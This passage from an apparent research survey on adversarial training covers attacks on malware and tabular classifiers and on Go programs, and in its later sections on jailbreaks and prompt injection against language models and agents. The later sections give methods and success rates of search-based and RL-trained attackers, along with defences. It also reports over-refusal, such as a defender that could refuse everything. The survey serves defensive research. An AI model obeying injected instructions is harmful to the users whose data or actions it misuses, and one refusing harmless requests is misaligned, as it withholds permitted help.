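|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | | 90% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 28 s | 30% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 45 s | 16% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 63 s | 13% | 94.8% |
| 10 | 101 s | 9% | 94.6% |

A single pass gave most of the benefit, so a weak search was enough for training here, as long as it made the right kind of change. The next table shows how often each attack succeeded after training on each kind of example. In the second and third rows, the researchers trained a separate model for each attack.

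| Training examples | Moved code | Replaced instructions | Appended bytes | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Random valid edits | 78% | 26% | 79% | Not reported |
| Guided valid edits | 9% | 7% | 30% | 90.1% to 95.2% |
| Invalid byte changes | 64% | 10% | 48% | About 86% |
| Guided valid edits of all three kinds | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

Random edits did little, unlike the random synonym swaps that worked fairly well for film reviews. They also saved little time, since guided edits of the first and third kinds took at most 20% longer to make. The model trained on all three attacks was also more accurate on file changes it had not seen in training, at 49% compared with 23% for the original model. All these tests used only 100 malicious files, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

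The invalid examples come from a gradient method that changes the most influential bytes regardless of whether the program still runs. Training on them gave some protection against all three attacks, whereas training on PGD's impossible examples had done almost nothing against AIMED. One likely reason is that the gradient method changes the same bytes that the detector reads, much as the byte-appending attack does. Dyrmishi and colleagues' detector was a random forest, so they had to run PGD on a separate neural network. But training on invalid files lowered the detection rate by ten points, more than training on working malware did.

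In a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) return to this faster kind of training and also try to speed up testing. They report indirect measures of robustness that can be used to identify the most robust of several detectors with 20–50% of the usual computation.

### Neural networks for tables

Gradient attacks on tables have improved since C-PGD. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes CAPGD, which adjusts its step size and recalculates dependent columns after every step. CAPGD is 75 times faster than MoEvA2 but finds fewer adversarial examples. The paper's combined attack, CAA, therefore runs CAPGD first and then MoEvA2's search, and is up to five times faster than the search alone.

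The same three researchers applied CAA to more than 200 models in *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). The table gives accuracy for four of the networks, counting only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing links or rejected loans:

| Data and network | Unaltered | CAPGD | CAA | After adversarial training: unaltered / CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links, STG | 93% | 73% | 58% | 94% / 90% |
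| Loans, TabTransformer | 70% | 27% | 8% | 74% / 70% |
| Botnets, VIME | 95% | 95% | 41% | 95% / 94% |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96% | 96% | 0% | Below 1% / below 1% |

On the botnet data, CAPGD found no adversarial examples for any of the five network designs tested, although two of them were badly vulnerable to other attacks. Adversarial training protected VIME almost completely but made TabNet miss nearly all botnet traffic, even without an attack. For ordinarily trained models, resistance to attacks that ignore the rules didn't predict resistance to attacks that obey them.

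The benchmark's malware networks all had at least 93% accuracy under CAA, even without adversarial training, but this is weak evidence that they would withstand edits to real files. The benchmark's features come from the same collection of files on which AIMED fooled a random forest about a quarter of the time. AIMED's edits changed the features so much that the edited files may fall outside the benchmark's distance limit.

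Newer models for tables predict a record's label by reading it together with labelled example records, without being trained on that table. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two of these models on the loan data. Accuracy under CAA was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for an ordinary STG network. They then replaced some of the example records with adversarial versions, step by step, without changing the model's weights. In the best case they cite, this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%.

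An adversarially trained STG network reached 81.5% in the same study, well above the 66.4% that an ordinarily trained one scores on unaltered records in TabularBench. Both figures count only loans that the model should reject, so adversarial training probably made the network reject more applicants in general, including some who would have repaid.

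## Go programs trained against searching opponents

An attack on a program that plays Go takes a whole game, whereas a loan applicant or a malware author submits one altered input and the model answers once. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The attacker plays against the program, called the victim, and the attack succeeds if the attacker wins. The attacker may make any legal move and chooses each one based on the victim's replies so far.

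An attacker could beat a Go program just by playing better, without exploiting any particular flaw. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore looked for an attacker that loses to human amateurs but beats a program that can beat human professionals. Such a win is the counterpart of an adversarial example, because the program goes wrong where an ordinary player would not.

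The attacks targeted KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Self-play resembles adversarial training because each side learns from the other's attempts to win, and idealised versions of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons to expect robustness in Go: the attacker has few legal moves each turn, the programs play far better than people, and robustness need not conflict with ordinary playing strength.

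### Predicting the victim's replies

KataGo's network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, using the network's estimates instead of random simulations. The amount of search is the number of visits per move, where each visit is one walk down the search tree to evaluate a position. With 64 visits per move, a KataGo network from late 2023 played better than any human. The attacker can run the victim's network on any position but can't see its weights or compute gradients through it.

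Ordinary tree search looks for the replies that are best for the opponent. An attacker needs to know which replies this particular victim is likely to choose, and adversarial Monte Carlo tree search gets them from the victim's own network. Whenever it is the victim's turn in the search tree, the program draws a reply at random from the probabilities that the victim's network gives. On the attacker's own turns, it follows the move with the highest value of

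$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $x$ is the current position and $c$ is the position after the move. $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result below $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the attacker's network gives the move, and $\alpha$ controls how much the search explores. $S$ is the number of positions in that part of the tree, excluding unfinished ones where the victim is to move.

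The second term steers the search towards moves it has rarely tried, as in the tree searches over edits, but here it favours those that the attacker's network gives a high probability.

A simple example shows why predicting the victim matters. The attacker can set a trap or make a solid move:

| Attacker's move | Victim's reply | Probability of the reply | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
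| Trap | Correct | 10% | 5% |
| Trap | Blunder | 90% | 95% |
| Solid move | Any | 100% | 30% |

With enough visits, an ordinary search finds the correct reply and values the trap at about 5%, so it plays the solid move. The adversarial search values the trap at 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 95% = 86%, so it plays the trap.

These predictions describe a victim that doesn't search. A victim that searches will find more of the correct replies, so the attacker may overestimate its chances. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also tried simulating the victim's full search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Their final attacker did no better with this more accurate version against victims using up to 128 visits, so they kept the simpler one.

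### Training against a frozen victim

The attacker has its own network, which starts with random weights and learns from games against a frozen copy of the victim. The network trains only on the attacker's turns, because the aim is to exploit the victim, not imitate it. As in self-play, it learns to predict the result of the game and the moves that its search will choose. Training therefore computes gradients only for the attacker's weights.

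An attacker with random weights would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it starts against an early version and moves on to a stronger one each time its win rate passes a threshold. Once the attacker can beat the latest network playing without search, it faces that network searching with more and more visits per move.

The first attacker trained this way exploited the fact that a game ends when both players pass in succession. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games against the network without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

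### The cyclic attack

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker leaves a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a large ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points beside it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside, but it evaluates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late. Losing so many stones decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

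More search helps KataGo resist the attacker, but not enough to be a practical defence. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays far above human level, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a program. The trained attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them.

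### Training on known positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its self-play training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. This defence reduced the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but Tseng and colleagues raised it to 92% by continuing the attacker's training against the defended program. In total, the attacker's training took only 8% as much computation as the victim's.

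How often the attackers win depends on how much the victim searches. The table shows results from both papers, with a different version of the cyclic attacker in each row:

| KataGo network | Attacker's win rate, 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97% | |
| May 2023 | 47% | |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

Another attacker, trained from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, found a different flaw in the December 2023 network. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. The rules forbid recreating an earlier board position, so the recapture is illegal. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

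KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attacker to the training. By May 2024, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, and the cyclic attacker's at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. The attacker in the table's last row then needed only 293 GPU-days of further training (on V100 graphics processors) to beat the new network, compared with 1,098 to train the attacker for the December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues think that attacker took longer to train because of its training schedule and an unlucky choice of strategy, so the comparison doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to attack.

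### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had added positions by hand and only occasionally. Tseng and colleagues automated the process and made robustness the priority. Starting from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker, they repeated two steps:

1. **Defend.** Train the victim until its win rate against the latest attacker stops rising. The victim plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.
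2. **Attack.** Freeze the new victim and train the attacker against it, beginning with few victim visits and increasing them as the attacker improves.

Each victim quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits. It could also beat all the earlier attackers, probably because their games remained in its training data. But it rarely won every game, even though these attackers play badly by ordinary standards.

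After nine rounds, the researchers tested the final victim against the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against. They also trained two new attackers that had no access to the intermediate victims:

| Attacker | Computation, compared with the victim's | Win rate, 512 visits | Win rate, 4,096 visits | Win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | 26% | | 59% | 42% |
| New attacker A | Just under 5% | 81% | 4% | |
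| New attacker B | 9% | 91% | 5% | |

All three attackers used cyclic attacks. Attacker A surrounds a ring of KataGo's stones held together by normally secure connections, leaving many of its own stones open to capture. KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of these stones, but it defends a connection instead and loses the whole ring. The attackers used 600 visits, slightly more than the victim's 512, but this doesn't explain their success, since attacker A still won 13% of games with no search at all.

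The 5% figure overstates how much computation the defence took, because most of the victim's computation went into learning Go. Training the original network took 21,681 of the victim's 28,296 GPU-days. The remaining 6,615 went into the defence, including training the attackers it needed. Attacker A took 1,401 GPU-days, or about 21% of the defence's total. The defence therefore took about five times as much computation as the attack, rather than twenty times as much.

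The defence made attacks harder. The original attacker had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, while the two new ones won at most 5%. Their progress had also levelled off by the end of training. Longer training might still work, since the original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved. The ninth attacker's 42% win rate also shows that the victim still has weaknesses when it uses a lot of search.

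The defence somewhat weakened the program's ordinary play. The June 2022 network won 66% of games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits, but the victim still played far better than any human.

### Too few attacks, or weak generalisation?

One explanation for the remaining weakness is that the victim was trained on too few kinds of attack. Each attacker started from the previous one, and all of them used rings, differing mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, KataGo's developer argued that cyclic positions can vary far more than this. The ring may be large or small, may enclose a living or a dying group, and may be in a race to capture another group outside it. Once an attacker has found a flaw that works, its training doesn't push it to find others, so each attacker probably finds only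 one or two.

Finding attacks also took far more compute than learning to resist them. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282. Because a victim needs so little compute to learn to resist a fixed attack, Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap in robustness. That would require much faster ways to find attacks.

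The other explanation is that the network generalises poorly from the attacks it is trained on. The variants look similar to people, and a person who knows how to beat one can almost certainly beat them all. The final victim had trained against nine attackers and still lost to the next one. KataGo's developer agrees that too little of what the network learns about ordinary capturing races carries over to rings, which are rare in self-play.

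These explanations are compatible, because a network that generalises poorly needs more examples. The results are stronger evidence for poor generalisation, since nine variants would be more than enough for a person, but they don't show how many variants the network would need. A better test would be to train a victim against many independently trained attackers and measure whether each new attack takes more computation to find.

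The gift attack may have the opposite cause. According to KataGo's developer, similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, where giving up the two stones is harmless. The rule against repeating positions almost never matters, and changing it doesn't change the network's predictions for these positions. The network seems to have generalised too far from the usual case. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than the cyclic mistake.

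### Replacing the convolutional network

All the programs known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack were probably built on convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go from scratch by self-play.

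With 32,768 visits, the transformer played at about the level of the best humans, and a stronger setting won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where seeing the whole board should be easier.

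The weakness therefore does not depend on convolution, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots does little to make a program explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim to approach an unexploitable strategy. Such methods have worked in the board game Stratego, but the researchers did not test either idea in Go.

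### Results from 2025 and 2026

A network that mixes both designs has done better on known attacks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternated between convolutional and transformer layers. They trained both on a million human games and tested them on 24 games played by the original cyclic attacker. The mixed network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the attacker had played those games against KataGo, and old attacks are a poor test of a new model, as the TextFooler results on film reviews showed. An attacker trained against the mixed network might do much better.

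*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found weaknesses in programs trained by self-play on small versions of poker and other games. The attacker removes some of the victim's available moves, and the victims did not recover with longer training. Choosing which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. A Go opponent can't remove moves in this way. Losing good moves would also hurt a perfect player, so not all of the damage comes from the victim's mistakes.

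*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where game-playing programs fail. It uses neither gradients nor a trained attacker, and it collects many different failures. Such a search might provide the variety that the nine rounds lacked, with less compute than training a new attacker each time.

KataGo's first official release with transformer support came out in July 2026, after these attacks, and its self-play training began switching to transformers in late August. The project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all their predecessors, but its announcements include no tests against cyclic attacks. Given how the earlier transformer fared, the new networks' greater strength is little reason to expect that the weakness is gone. Neither these announcements nor the other recent studies report a defence that has held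 against an attacker newly trained to beat it.

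## Language models trained against automated attackers

A game of Go ends with a score, but someone has to decide which of a language model's free-text outputs count as errors. Two kinds of attack get most of the attention. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email, web page or other document, and the model errs if it follows them instead of doing what its user asked. The allowed set is usually any text, up to some length, in the places the attacker controls, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original input.

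### Why gradients guide poorly

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can't change a token slightly, so the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping one token for another, as with HotFlip's word changes. A second difficulty, described by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, is that a harmful reply can be worded in many ways, and the model writes it one token at a time. With a classifier, the attacker can raise a loss computed from the probability of the one correct label. To use the gradient of a loss that measures whether a reply is harmful, the attacker would have to generate the whole reply and then backpropagate through every step.

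Attackers get around this by picking a fixed opening for the reply, $t_1,\dots,t_m$, and looking for an input $x$ that makes it likely:

$$\min_x\ -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(t_j\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

This takes one forward pass, and a model that has begun a harmful reply usually continues it. But the opening is only a stand-in for the behaviour. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the chatbot Vicuna swore as the attack intended, then added that it was kidding. The loss also gives a poor score to an input that leads to a harmful reply with a different opening.

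### The brute-force test of 2023

Carlini and colleagues tried two gradient-guided attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, letting each choose 30 tokens to add after the user's question. ARCA made GPT-2 produce a chosen toxic phrase in 84% of tests, and GBDA did so in 16%. Against Vicuna, which its developers had fine-tuned to avoid such output, the rates were only 8% and 1%, either because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak.

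To find out, the researchers built puzzles with known solutions. For example, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but a few preceding texts, such as one with an open bracket, make it write something else. The researchers put up to a million short token sequences in front of a passage, recorded what GPT-2 wrote next, and chose the rarest result as the target. The attacks then had to find any sequence that produced that target.

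| Tokens the attack could choose | Puzzles solved by ARCA | Puzzles solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force had solved every puzzle, so the attacks' failure against Vicuna did not show that Vicuna was robust. The researchers also attacked models that accept both pictures and text. They ran PGD on the pixels of an image, which are continuous inputs, and got the toxic output every time. They conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed.

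That conjecture has held up. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appeared later in 2023, uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model to choose among them. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that GCG fooled undefended film-review classifiers built on language models 97% to 99% of the time. But these classifiers have a single correct label for each review, which makes the attack easier.

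In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind dropped GCG, a gradient-based attack, after preliminary tests because a gradient-free beam search that compared output probabilities was more efficient at finding injections that worked across many conversations. Against Gemini 2.0 without its usual safeguards, at least one of their three search attacks succeeded on over 70% of test conversations in every scenario, and building a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

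### Three kinds of attacker

Gradient-ranked token swaps, as in GCG, need the victim's weights, and the resulting text is often gibberish.

Other attackers search over whole texts, with a second language model proposing the edits. In one of Shi and colleagues' attacks, that model drafts an injection, the victim's probability of taking the harmful action is the score, and a critic model suggests improvements. Another is a tree search that branches from promising drafts and prunes the rest. It uses only the victim's output, and counts how many character edits separate that output from the harmful command, which gives a more gradual signal than checking whether the command appears. An evolutionary version keeps a population of drafts and has the language model rewrite the best of them. None of these searches changes the weights of the model that proposes the edits.

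Reinforcement learning does change them. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For one harmful request, the attacker writes several attempts $p_1,\dots,p_G$, the victim answers each, and a judge model scores the answers $r_1,\dots,r_G$ by how fully they comply. Each attempt's advantage is its score relative to the group:

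$$A_g=\frac{r_g-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Leaving out terms that limit the size of each update, the attacker's weights $\theta_A$ then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}A_g\,\nabla_{\theta_A}\log\pi_{\theta_A}(p_g)$$

where $\pi_{\theta_A}(p_g)$ is the probability that the attacker writes attempt $p_g$. If four attempts score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, their advantages are −0.76, −0.76, −0.15 and +1.68, so the update makes texts like the fourth more likely. The only gradient here is the attacker's own. The victim contributes nothing but the answers that the judge scores, so the attacker can train against a model it reaches only through an online service.

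The formula also teaches the attacker nothing when all four attempts fail completely, because their advantages are all zero. An attacker that rarely succeeds at first therefore needs partial credit or an easier starting task. Bullwinkel and colleagues score the attacker's own text as well as the victim's answer, and train on single messages before whole conversations. Their best attacker, with 14 billion parameters, got GPT-4.1 to comply with about 90% of harmful requests in conversations of up to five turns. The same model with the same instructions but no attack training achieved about 60%. Removing a model's tendency to refuse isn't enough to match the trained attacker, since models that other researchers had modified only in this way did no better than the one without attack training.

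### Models that score text

Some language models score text instead of writing it, which makes errors easy to define. Search engines use them to rank pages, and developers use them as reward models to score a chatbot's answers during its training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, count an attack as successful if edits to a worse text lift its score above that of a better one. They also insert an unrelated sentence into a good text, which shouldn't raise its score.

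For most of their training methods, the program makes one altered version $x'$ of each text $x$ and adds a penalty if the alteration raises the score $s$:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\ s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the penalty counts. PGD training instead changes the token embeddings and adds the ordinary loss on the changed embeddings. The test attacks are far stronger than the training ones. A beam search keeps 16 texts, tries 16 changes to each, and repeats this up to 512 times, which can take over 130,000 runs of the model.

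The table gives success rates against the reward models. The number in brackets is the average number of steps the search needed, counting failures as 512.

| Training | Random typos and word changes | HotFlip swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.33% |
| Random typos and word changes | 67% (256) | 88% (176) | 96% (71) | 1.79% |
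| HotFlip swaps | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD on embeddings | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% |
| All four | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% |

Random typos, which take no search, were surprisingly good training examples and did better than PGD against every attack in the table. Combining the four methods nearly tripled the number of steps that random edits and HotFlip swaps needed. The combination helped much less against swaps proposed by a language model, an attack that doesn't need the weights. A test with a budget of 50 steps would have made the hardened models look much safer than they are.

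Protection also carried over poorly between edits and insertions. On the rerankers, which reorder a list of search results, training on random edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%, while training on insertions cut it to 0.2%. The combined training lowered the reward models' ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%, and slightly improved the search models.

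Training a chatbot with a reward model amounts to a search attack on the reward model, even when nobody intends one, because training favors high-scoring answers, including some that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with both ordinary and hardened reward models and had another language model compare the results. It preferred the chatbot trained with the hardened reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other in 39% to 43%. The gain is small but statistically significant, and the chatbots trained with hardened reward models also drifted less from their starting model.

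### Optimised and random suffixes

He et al. compared ways of training the film-review classifiers mentioned above. The attacker adds a meaningless suffix that is either optimised with GCG or sampled at random to the end of a review. R2D2 trains on a store of optimised suffixes that it keeps refreshing. Continuous adversarial training runs PGD on the token embeddings, much as FreeLB does, while latent adversarial training runs it on activations inside the network. They also propose a more efficient variant of latent training that finds its attacks on a slimmed-down copy of the network. The number of parameters this variant updates is less than 0.01% of the number in these two models.

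The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with compute per training step in trillions of operations:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: random / GCG | Compute | Qwen 2.5 3B: random / GCG | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% / 97% | | 98% / 99% | |
| R2D2 | 8% / 58% | 3,750 | 7% / 35% | 331 |
| Continuous | 1% / 8% | 185 | 3% / 35% | 76 |
| Latent | 0% / 2% | 167 | 6% / 10% | 66 |
| Cheaper latent variant | 5% / 15% | 140 | 38% / 26% | 39 |

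Latent training beat training on real suffixes even when the test used real suffixes, and on Llama it took less than a twentieth of the compute. He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more rounds. Still, the result is evidence that a language model can learn to resist text found by search without training on it, at least when the task is classification and the attack is a suffix. FreeLB's results against synonym swaps were more mixed.

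Search is still needed for testing. On Qwen, random suffixes broke the lower-compute variant more often than GCG did. He and colleagues suspect that the random suffixes exploited the model's tendency to turn negative reviews into positive ones, which GCG didn't fully expose. An evaluation with only GCG would have overstated the model's robustness.

Their pruning experiments show how much a poor inner maximisation can weaken the defence. On a third model, Pythia 1.4B, GCG succeeded 26% of the time when the training attacks were found on the full network. The success rate rose to 33% when they were found on a copy without a quarter of certain internal units, and to 89% when half the units were removed. The choice of units also mattered, since removing a random quarter gave 95%, almost as bad as no defence.

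### Training attacker and defender together

Bullwinkel and colleagues' full method, AdvGRPO, trains both the attacker and the defender. After the attacker's head start, training alternates between ten steps of updates to the attacker and ten to the defender. The defender earns reward for not complying with harmful requests and for answering harmless ones helpfully. Without the second reward, it could maximize its reward by refusing everything.

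They compared it with two earlier methods. Self-RedTeam has one model play both roles, and AdvGame trains two models on preferences between pairs of outputs. All the defenders started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first three columns of figures show attack success on collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests, and the last shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

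| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

The larger attacker produced the more robust defender. Giving the attacker no head start made the defender weaker on average, because defending against weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, so the defender soon has little left to learn from. AdvGame was more robust than AdvGRPO on two of the three collections but refused more of the harmless requests in the last column. On a different set of harmless requests, however, AdvGame answered 94.4% and AdvGRPO with the larger attacker answered 88.8%, so neither method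 is clearly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

AdvGRPO's main weakness is that its attacker settled on a few ways of framing requests as training went on. This may explain why the defender still did poorly on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in an unfamiliar style. Like the Go attackers, the attacker gets no extra reward for finding new attacks instead of repeating old ones that work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to make its choice of tokens less predictable. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead, but didn't test this.

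These benchmarks also use fixed prompts. They measure whether the defender learned something general, but not how often an attacker trained against the finished defender would succeed.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test with agents, language models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. Its attacker places several injections during a task and revises the later ones after seeing how the agent reacted. Each side trains against both the latest version of the other and stored earlier versions, so the agent keeps facing old attacks and the attacker faces varied defences.

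In a final stage, the program uses the stored attackers against two other language models and keeps the runs in which the model finished its task and the attack failed. The agent then learns to imitate 5,760 demonstrations, which consist of these runs and some successful runs without an injection.

| Training | Fixed injections succeed | Adaptive injections succeed | Task completed safely under adaptive attack |
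|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed injections | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Joint training, latest opponents only | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Joint training, stored opponents added | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then demonstrations | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Joint training helped, but most of the improvement came from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the agent already does some of the time, while a demonstration can show it a safe way to complete a task that it would rarely find by itself. With equal amounts of demonstration data, both joint training beforehand and using trained attackers to collect the data improved the result.

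The 0.2% figure might be higher with an attacker retrained against the finished agent. The attacker in this test adapted its text within each task, but its weights were frozen, and every agent faced the same attacker.

### What developers report

Google DeepMind generated attacks offline to train Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues collected successful injections against an earlier Gemini, had a language model expand them into many thousands of variants, and paired each with a response that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned the new model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning.

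Gemini 2.5 looked much more secure than Gemini 2.0 against a set of old injections, whose success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers then ran new searches against each model to make it leak a passport number. The training data had included attacks on the email tool but none on the calendar tool.

| Search | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
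|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor and critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search with random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Gibberish attacks nearly stopped working on Gemini 2.5, but fluent instructions often still worked. Shi and colleagues think the fluent attacks still worked partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable, and some models that follow instructions better are easier to attack. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of adversarial training from the effects of other changes between versions. It also covers only the model itself, without the safeguards in Google's products.

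Here too, a failed search may not mean that the model is robust. In earlier tests of eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0, an attack built against the undefended model did better in 8 of 24 cases than one built against the defended model. Shi and colleagues compare this to gradient masking.

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-5-Mini on fresh attacks so that it puts instructions from the system and the developer above those from users and documents. The tasks are simple, such as never revealing a PIN, so a short program can check whether the model obeyed. For each task, a language model without safety training writes a conflicting message, tries it on the current GPT-5-Mini, sees whether the model passed the check, and revises the message. Its last attempt goes into training. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder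 because it has to beat a model that keeps improving.

The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model, usually offering a $510 bounty for each combination of model and task type. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against it (52 compared with 33). The training had included permitted tasks that looked forbidden, to teach the model not to refuse needlessly. Without them, the average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Training made the model somewhat worse at ordinary chat, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 71% to 66%.

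OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that work on the company's browser agent. Before settling on an injection, the attacker can test drafts in a simulator that returns the agent's reasoning and actions, which outsiders can't see. In one attack it found, an email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all users, but the post doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before or after. A later system, GPT-Red (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains its attacker against several defenders at once and uses the attacks in defensive training.

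### Does it help to attack during training?

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke three defences trained on existing attacks, using adaptive attackers that succeeded at least 96% of the time. They argue from experience with image models that training on attacks gives meaningful robustness only if the attacks are optimised inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used there.

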